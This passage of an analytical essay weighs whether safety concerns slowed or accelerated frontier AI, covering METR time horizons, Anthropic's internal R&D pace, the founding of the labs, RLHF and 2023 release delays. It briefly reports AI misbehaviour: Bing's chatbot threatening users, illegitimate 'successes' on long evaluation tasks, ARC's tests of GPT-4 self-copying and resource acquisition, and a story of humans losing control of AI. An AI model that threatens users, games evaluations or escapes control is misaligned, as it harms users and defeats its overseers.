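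The gap has several more ordinary explanations, and the simplest is that new generations take a long time. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 nearly three years later. On that schedule, GPT-5 would not have been due by March 2024, with or without a debate about safety. It arrived in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, slightly sooner than GPT-4 had followed GPT-3.

Chips were also scarce. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that OpenAI was so short of them that it would prefer people to use its products less. Running ChatGPT took up the same hardware that a new training run would have needed.

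Cost probably mattered too. Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so a run ten times larger could have cost close to a billion dollars, unless chips and methods improved. A company can spend that much, but only after raising the money and building the data centre.

The other labs were still catching up. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Anthropic released an arguably better model about 19 months later. The other labs made rapid progress while closing that gap, but none of it shows up in a chart of the best public model.

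These explanations would probably have produced a year's gap by themselves, so the gap is only weak evidence that safety concerns were responsible. Safety work, such as the six months OpenAI spent on it for GPT-4, could still have contributed. But if OpenAI was waiting for chips to train GPT-5, safety work that its staff did in the meantime wouldn't have added to the delay, because training couldn't have started until the chips arrived.

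### Measuring pace by the length of tasks

Labs could in principle waste money and compute, so a more direct way to measure the pace of development is to test what the models can do. The best-known attempt is by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon." A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

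METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays experts to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Models tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

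In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023. Those rates are equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a similar fit of 129 days by October 2026.

On this measure too, the frontier moved slowly for about a year after GPT-4 and then sped up sharply, so the average is weaker evidence against a slowdown in 2023 than it looks. In METR's original estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 14 months later, had a horizon of about nine minutes. That is less than one doubling, whereas the later pace would have produced three in the same period. GPT-5 then reached two hours and 17 minutes in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

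Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an explanation for the change. It fits different curves to four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts later models. Three measures (METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and Epoch AI's general index) sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

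If that is right, the slow stretch ended because labs found a better method in 2024, and we need not assume they had been holding back before. They might have found the method sooner without safety concerns, but I know of no evidence for this, and its appeal to the labs was obvious once it worked.

The measurements have become less reliable as the models have improved. METR warns that its tasks can't properly measure horizons above 16 hours, and according to Metavert, reviewers found that on tasks longer than eight hours at least 16% of apparent successes were illegitimate. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. These problems make the latest figures uncertain, but they hardly affect the comparison between 2023 and 2025, when horizons were still minutes or a few hours.

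### The pace inside Anthropic in 2026

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

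The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, and guessed that about 80% of the faster progress came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

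The estimated doubling depends on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement.

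METR's inclusion of unreleased models affected whether progress appeared to be accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The same limitation applies to 2023. The public saw no successor to GPT-4 for a year, but it could not see what the labs were training.

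News coverage contrasted the development described in the report with Anthropic's calls for a slowdown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry on 12 September to slow the pace at which it improves its models. The dates make the contrast less damning. METR studied three recent unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amodei's appeal came too late to affect most of that work. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Claude Opus 5.5, which came out ten days after the appeal, but a model released that soon would already have been trained.

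The report's main limitation as evidence about 2023 is that its baseline begins in March 2024. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, some of the doubling in 2026 is a return to normal. Low growth starting in 2023 would be consistent with a slowdown caused by safety concerns, but the chip shortage and the wait for reasoning models would also explain it, and the evidence for those explanations is much better.

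In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new base model by more than a month to protect its models from theft. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, but believes there was some delay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If METR's estimate is also right, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before while at least one project was more than a month late.

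## The case that safety concerns sped AI up

A stranger argument is that without fear of AI, Anthropic would not exist, OpenAI might not either, and the field would have moved more slowly. On this view, *T* − *T*₀ is negative, meaning frontier models exist sooner than they would have without safety concerns.

Most people who make this argument are worried about AI, and some blame themselves. In July 2026 Elon Musk told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance. He now thinks that this and Anthropic's later split from OpenAI sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI) by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind raise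 money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but there is good evidence that worry about AI helped start all three labs.

### Worry as a reason to start a lab

DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run. Jaan Tallinn, another early DeepMind investor, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and later signed the pause letter.

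OpenAI's founders left the best record of their motives, because a lawsuit made much of their correspondence public. LessWrong's compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, begins in May 2015, when Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". Musk testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had helped inspire OpenAI by not caring enough about AI safety (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two other co-founders as saying Musk also feared that Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

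Fear of DeepMind then became a reason to hurry. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and asked for "a high sense of urgency". OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in making Musk look bad, told the jury that Musk used to turn up every few weeks and occasionally yell at people for not moving fast enough.

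In January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

In 2023, Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter that he signed. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI remarked that "despite these risks" he was building a company in the same field.

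The usual reply is that someone else would have built the same technology. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Sales to video game players funded much of the development of the chips used for AI. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would have worked on AI regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote.

This is less convincing for the years before ChatGPT, because Google had the transformer and didn't bet heavily on it. The journalist Karen Hao describes how Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. He wanted a long lead over less careful rivals so OpenAI would have time to make its models safe. By her account, Google's leaders didn't agree to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them.

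One participant in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argued that "believers", rather than financial incentives, were driving the push towards AGI. Others said Meta and Inflection would carry on even if those labs shut down. These companies are poor examples of independent rivals, since a DeepMind co-founder ran Inflection and Meta committed fully only after ChatGPT's release.

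By 2023, though, everyone had seen what was possible, and the reply became much stronger. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, disputes even this later version, arguing that governments would take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product might cause extinction. That might slow AI down by changing policy, but it doesn't suggest that the remaining companies would be unable to build the same models.

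### Human feedback made chatbots usable

A language model that has only learned to predict text will often continue a question instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps to fix this in three steps:

1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one.
2. Engineers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. They adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second.

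Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and their colleagues published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano saw this as alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend, but it also made AI more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. The smaller model had also learned from example answers that people had written, so RLHF alone doesn't explain the result. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT.

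In January 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his contributions to RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

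He thought the effect was small, mainly because simpler methods, such as training a model on good example dialogues, worked nearly as well, and because companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered commercially. He thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people who helped train large language models in the first place.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano called the $10 billion unreasonable, but they had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting everything that companies spent on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023, so he was claiming an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, but they still disagreed about the effect on timelines. Christiano guessed that without the release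 of ChatGPT, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI.

The release dates provide a rough check on the 16-week figure. Christiano thought people were underestimating language models and would have realised this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, even without ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by at most 15 weeks, and it probably brought AGI forward by less, since AI research needs more than money. A 16-week speedup would require a more lasting effect, such as drawing more companies into the race. Habryka did worry about that, especially about Google and Microsoft.

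He thought he had found further evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened its users. Some speculated that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might be the difference between a viable product and an embarrassing one. But others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

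Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends RLHF as real safety research, partly because the company's later safety methods built on it. This is a good reason to have done the work, but the work could still have affected the pace of AI, since the same method can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

### Warnings as advertising

Warnings about AI can attract investors by advertising its power. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse, and got far more attention than it had for its previous model. Warnings can also lead governments to invest in AI. During the Bletchley summit the British government tripled its planned spending on public AI supercomputers to £300 million, though these machines were for researchers and were much smaller than the AI labs' own.

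The timing makes safety warnings a weak explanation for the AI boom of 2023. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, so investors could already try the product themselves when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Warnings probably mattered more before 2020, when few people took AGI seriously and books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were among the main reasons to think about it.

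### Anthropic as a rival

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a lab that would put safety first. In *Core views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them. It acknowledged "a difficult trade-off", because safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Anthropic said it therefore didn't generally publish research that makes models more capable, and had initially kept Claude for safety research instead of releasing it.

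Even a lab that shows restraint can make its rivals hurry. One LessWrong commenter put about a 30% chance on OpenAI having built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another replied that the decision to release ChatGPT was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic deserved credit for passing up the chance to go first. Both could be right, but the first claim is a guess about what happened inside OpenAI, which also had to worry about Google.

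A more bitter dispute concerns whether Anthropic led people to believe it would not push the frontier. According to accounts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, believed it had an explicit policy against doing so. The writer Gwern Branwen got much the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would train the best models it could for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested, reportedly thought so too. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version as better than its rivals on most common tests.

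Some Anthropic employees have responded that this was never an explicit commitment, although it may have been the company's de facto strategy for a while. *Core views* is consistent with that. In it, Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress and aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, but it didn't promise to stay behind. It also said it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was "smaller", which one reader took to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead.

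Nobody seems to have published a written promise, so the accusation of a broken commitment depends on people's memories of private conversations. Still, three people are unlikely to have all misheard in the same way. At the very least, Anthropic's leaders seem to have reassured investors more than the company's later actions justified. How much this affected the pace of AI is a separate question, because a lab that had promised nothing would have put the same pressure on OpenAI.

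### Researchers who held back

Some researchers also withheld their work because they feared it would accelerate AI. Yudkowsky's institute made most of its new research private by default in 2018, and Anthropic's policy on capabilities research had a similar aim.

Christiano thought this kind of caution could go too far. In the same January 2023 assessment, he complained that critics of RLHF seemed to want alignment researchers to avoid any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, and perhaps to avoid engineering altogether. Researchers would then learn much less about how real systems fail. He compared this approach to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

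He also doubted that holding back would delay AI by much. If AI seems less capable than it could be, people invest less now but catch up faster later, when they realise what they have missed. He estimated that this catch-up cancels most of the benefit of slowing down. If so, withholding useful work mainly delays safety research. Nobody knows how much useful work went unpublished, so it is hard to say how serious this loss was.

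### Guesses about the total effect

People involved in these debates have offered guesses that run from days to decades, partly because they are imagining the absence of different things.

| Who guessed | What would have been absent | How much later AGI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
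| A LessWrong commenter | The safety community's influence | Less than 4 years |
| Another commenter | The safety community's influence | About 5 years |

A third commenter had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years and was surprised by the figure of five. Habryka thought the influence was large but saw only about a 3% chance that it had sped AI up by more than a decade. None of these people had a way to measure the effect, and several said so.

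The commenter who guessed less than four years was willing to suppose that safety concerns had given the field a ten-year head start. A head start shrinks because latecomers have better chips and can copy what works. For example, if one field starts in 2015 and takes ten years to reach some level of capability, and another starts in 2020 and takes seven, the second starts five years later but arrives only two years later.

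David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote a story about what he calls a quiet AGI timeline, in which nobody prominent worries about AGI and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI exists. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models as office software, and the public notices them only in 2025. Companies start scaling the models up years later than in reality, but with much better chips. By early 2027 they are spending billions on models that Manheim compares to a future GPT-6, with hardly any safety research to draw on. People lose control of AI at about the time some forecasters expect in the real world.

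Manheim says that the story isn't evidence. It depends on some convenient assumptions, including that the makers of the most advanced chip-making equipment license their technology widely, so that chips are plentiful when the companies want them. If chips were scarce, the late start could delay AGI. But the story does show that someone can accept everything above about how the labs began and still think that safety concerns barely changed when AGI will arrive.

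### The net effect

The sign of *T* − *T*₀ depends on when we imagine safety concerns disappearing. If nobody had worried about AI since 2010, frontier AI would probably have been less advanced in 2023. Over that longer period, then, safety concerns more likely sped AI up than slowed it down, though we don't know by how much.

If safety concerns had disappeared only in January 2023, AI would have lost any speedup from the publicity around that year's warnings and from competition among worried founders, but also any slowdown from safety testing and caution. These effects are much smaller than those of removing the concerns earlier, and the net result could go either way. OpenAI took the possible speedup seriously enough to commission forecasts of "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would intensify the race.

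Safety concerns can delay one release and still speed up the whole field. If worry about AI brought frontier models forward by two years and then held one of them back by six months, that model would still arrive 18 months earlier than it would have without the worry. Someone who counted only delays would find a six-month slowdown. Delays are also easier to count than speedups, because a lab can announce how long it spent on safety testing.

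## Release delays in 2023 and whether they slowed development

OpenAI reported a six-month delay for GPT-4. Anthropic held back its first Claude for about as long, Google kept its chatbots from the general public until after ChatGPT appeared, and regulators in Europe and China caused further delays. Each delay meant that people got to use a product later. It is much less clear that any of them delayed the next model, because that depends on whether the delay used up resources the next model needed.

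### GPT-4's six months

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document about the model's risks and what the company did to reduce them. In section 2.12, OpenAI wrote that it worried about a race between developers that would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch.

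Preventing a race is an unusual reason to delay a product. Companies normally delay to find and fix faults, and OpenAI had that reason too. But a delay meant to prevent a race can work even if testers find no faults, because rivals who haven't seen GPT-4 have less reason to hurry.

OpenAI also recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how concrete indicators of acceleration risk would change if it altered aspects of the launch such as the timing, the publicity and the way it made money from the model. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and launching more quietly than OpenAI had launched GPT-3.

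These forecasts are hard to judge because OpenAI didn't report how many forecasters took part, which indicators they predicted, how big an effect they expected or how sure they were. What OpenAI published is consistent with the extra six months holding rivals back by three months, which would have made delay a serious option for slowing the race, or by three days, which would hardly have mattered. The company also described its methods for forecasting acceleration as experimental.

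OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, which would have moved the launch to September 2023, and it didn't explain why in the system card. It did comment there on publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. This was presumably a reference to ChatGPT, which became famous without much of a campaign. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a livestreamed demonstration.

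By March the extra delay might not have achieved much. Google had been hurrying since December. On the day GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing chatbot it had introduced five weeks earlier had been running on the model. Some members of the public had therefore been using GPT-4, and complaining about its behaviour, before OpenAI officially released it.

Safety concerns don't account for all of the original wait, because OpenAI spent some of it making GPT-4 easier to use. OpenAI's figure also differs between versions of the system card, with six months in one and eight in another. The model finished training about seven months before launch, but "finished training" probably refers only to the first stage, before OpenAI taught it to follow instructions.

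Some of the work in those months was clearly about safety. More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI look for dangerous behaviour, and engineers trained the model to refuse requests for things like illicit advice. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. But other work made the product better as well as safer. For example, OpenAI's efforts to stop the model from making things up raised its accuracy on tests of factuality from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%.

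Suppose the product work alone would have taken four months and the safety work took six. If different people did the two at the same time, the safety work would have delayed GPT-4's release by two months. If the same people did one after the other, it would have delayed the release by six. OpenAI hasn't published enough to determine the actual delay, but a few months seems more likely than none.

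### The Claude that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022, but Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that training had just finished in the summer, and that ChatGPT came out about three months after Anthropic decided to wait. Claude launched publicly on 14 March 2023, so the wait lasted at least six months and perhaps as long as eleven. In 2025, Dario Amodei put the delay at "roughly six months" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

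His reasons there were that Anthropic wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and wasn't sure it wanted to be the company that started a race. In a podcast that NDTV covered in February 2026, he again said that releasing Claude might have set off an arms race and left too little time to build these systems safely. In 2023, Anthropic had given a more modest explanation, saying that it wanted to use the model for safety research first.

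Anthropic may also have had reasons other than safety for holding back its chatbot. It had about 50 employees in 2022 and might have struggled to run a chatbot for millions of people. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but Amodei couldn't have known this at the time because no one knew how popular a chatbot would be. He therefore knowingly gave up much less than it now seems. The story has also been good for the company. According to Perrigo, many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic would put safety above money, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, described the company's essential bet as showing that "a safer technology makes more money".

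That last point gives Anthropic a good reason to keep telling the story, but it doesn't explain the decision very well, because a startup that wanted attention in 2022 could have got more by releasing Claude. Gwern Branwen's impression that Anthropic would let others move first also dates from before ChatGPT. I think the restraint was probably real, even if a lack of staff or hardware made it easier.

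The delay can't have slowed the race by much. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic decided to hold back Claude. If Claude would have set off the same boom, holding it back postponed the boom by about three months. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by only one to four weeks, so he would presumably expect Anthropic's delay to matter even less. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

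The delay also didn't stop Anthropic from working on the next model. Its researchers could use Claude the whole time, and Claude 2 came out four months after the first public version. The delay could have slowed Anthropic mainly by reducing its funds, since a company that misses out on billions of dollars can buy fewer chips. Investments from Amazon and Google later in 2023 made up for a lot of this.

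### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google probably held its chatbots back longer than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Google unveiled LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but had let only a small number of people try it by the end of 2022. It opened Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023.

Google's staff and executives have given several reasons for this caution, and only some of them are about safety. In December 2022, Sundar Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* likewise attributes the delay to Google's concern for its business, reputation and customer relationships. Employees told Bloomberg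 that ethical concerns about putting the technology into search also played a part, according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023).

Google had good commercial reasons to worry about releasing a chatbot. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism in November 2022. Google's February 2023 advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares lost about $100 billion in value in a day. A company that cared only about profit would also have hesitated to add a chatbot that invents facts to the world's most popular search engine.

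ChatGPT's success changed Google's attitude within weeks. Pichai declared a "code red", and the company planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, according to a New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald. Google still planned to put accuracy and safety first in its demonstration of a search chatbot. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output but not necessarily prevent it. It also created a fast track for ethics reviews, the "Green Lane", and planned to "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take when releasing AI.

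Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google employees and reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a product might not need to reach 99% on the company's measure of fairness, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. Employees who tried Bard before its release reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In March, members of Gennai's team judged that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, and she overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter.

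Gennai responded that it wasn't solely her decision. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it on to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited experimental launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. Google still launched the product after a specific warning from its own reviewers, which is some of the clearest evidence from 2023 that competition outweighed caution.

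Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot had "a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway (NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). If so, the code red brought the launch forward only slightly. Pichai has an obvious interest in saying that Google wasn't far behind, but he was also in charge of the plan he describes.

Google is nevertheless the best candidate for a lab where caution about releases also slowed development. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's most advanced models, and often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Google also had less reason to build an enormous model while it had no chatbot to put it in. After ChatGPT came out, it merged its two main AI groups and started Gemini. But Google was speeding up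 in 2023. Any slowdown came mostly before then, and an unknown part of it was due to worries about Google's business.

### Waiting for regulators

Governments also delayed chatbot releases, mostly because of privacy and content rules. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, would still have applied if everyone had stopped worrying about dangerous AI in January 2023. So these delays shouldn't count as effects of safety concerns, at least in the sense people meant when they argued about the pause letter.

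Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the suspension of ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 over privacy concerns. The pause letter had become widely known a day earlier, but it was not the basis for the order. Liguori and Foco (2023) explain that the authority opened an urgent investigation after extensive media coverage of ChatGPT and a breach involving users' personal data and chats. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI wasn't properly telling people how it used their data.

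The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the authority's conditions for ending the suspension, which were about privacy and children. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its use of data, let people correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask Italian users to declare that they were adults. It also had to choose a different legal justification for training on users' data. None of the conditions concerned the model's capabilities or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

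OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. Fortune (2023) reports that the authority had said it didn't want to hamper the development of AI. Some requirements had later deadlines. For example, OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce a system for verifying users' ages. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, largely on a procedural point (PPC Land (2026)).

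Google opened Bard to people in the US and Britain on 21 March and planned an EU launch for mid-June. According to Silicon Republic, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Google in the EU, objected that it hadn't seen an assessment of Bard's effects on data protection. According to law firm Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023), Google made changes, including new controls over how it uses people's data, and announced the EU launch on 13 July. People in the EU waited nearly four months longer than Americans, but the regulator's objection explains only about one of those months. Google chose the rest of the delay, perhaps because it expected objections.

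Meanwhile Google released PaLM 2 and kept training Gemini, so the lack of European users doesn't seem to have delayed its models. Privacy law could in principle apply to training. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into whether Google should have assessed the risks to Europeans' personal data before using it to develop PaLM 2. But Google had released the model 16 months earlier, so the inquiry came too late to delay it.

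China had the longest of these waits, and Anthony Aguirre used it as his example to argue that governments can slow releases. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 but could offer it only to invited users. The government's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, after getting approval. Under the rules, companies that offer such services to the public must uphold "core socialist values", and those whose products could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Political content is one of the government's main concerns, so this assessment differs from the safety testing that the leading Western labs do, even though the Chinese word for "security" also means "safety".

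The rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. Baidu used this exemption and announced a better model, Ernie 3.5, in June, while most people in China were still waiting for permission to use its chatbot.

These three cases have some overlap with safety, since age checks protect children and general alarm about AI may have made regulators act faster. But even if we count all three as caused by safety concerns, they add up to a few months of restricted access in particular countries, and there is no sign that they delayed any model.

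### Why a late release need not make the next model late

Suppose a lab trains one model after another, each taking 12 months. The lab then decides to test every model for six months before releasing it, while the next model trains. Every release comes six months later than it would have without the testing, but the lab still releases a model every 12 months.

Suppose instead that the lab releases each model as soon as training ends, but safety work takes 10% of the chips and staff that training needs. If training slows in proportion, each model takes about 13.3 months (12 ÷ 0.9). The table shows the month the lab releases each model.

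| Model | No safety work | Six months of testing during the next training run | Safety work takes 10% of training resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 24 | 30 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 36 | 42 | 40 |
| 4 | 48 | 54 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 66 | 66.7 |

Testing delays each release by six months, and everyone can see this delay because the lab has a finished model that it isn't releasing. The loss of resources delays each model by more than the last, and by the fifth model it has become the larger delay. Only the loss of resources slows development, since with testing alone the lab still finishes training every model on time.

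More generally, if safety work takes a fraction *f* of the resources, the interval is 12 ÷ (1 − *f*) months. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group cited in the Bloomberg report, estimated that researchers building AI outnumbered those working on safety by 30 to 1. If safety took the same share of other resources as it did of researchers, a rough guess at *f* for 2023 is 1/31. The interval would then grow from 12 months to about 12.4, a delay of 12 days per model.

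That number could easily be wrong by a lot, because people and chips aren't interchangeable. An expert on chemical weapons who spends a month testing a model probably couldn't have sped up a training run. But a few of the best engineers might contribute far more to the next model than their share of the payroll. Still, safety would have to take about a third of a lab's resources to stretch a 12-month interval to 18 months, and nobody has produced evidence that it took close to that much in 2023.

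Apart from its effect on money, a late release can slow the next model by delaying data from users. OpenAI used conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as inaccurate to help train GPT-4 to make fewer things up, so a lab that releases its chatbot late also gets this kind of data late. The effect on OpenAI was probably small, because it had released ChatGPT while GPT-4 was still in testing. If testers find a serious fault, engineers may also have to stop working on the next model to fix the current one.

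The effect on other companies could be larger than any of these. ChatGPT's release made Google reorganise its AI research, and if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a year, Google might have started Gemini later. The field would then slow down, even though the lab that waited would lose no time on its own next model. Amodei hoped for this effect, and OpenAI's forecasters predicted it. A delay has this effect only while every lab with a similar product also waits, which in 2022 lasted about three months.

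### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Chivers (2025) summarised the report for Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives more detail. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days to evaluate o3, a new reasoning model. People involved complained that the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and sources blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

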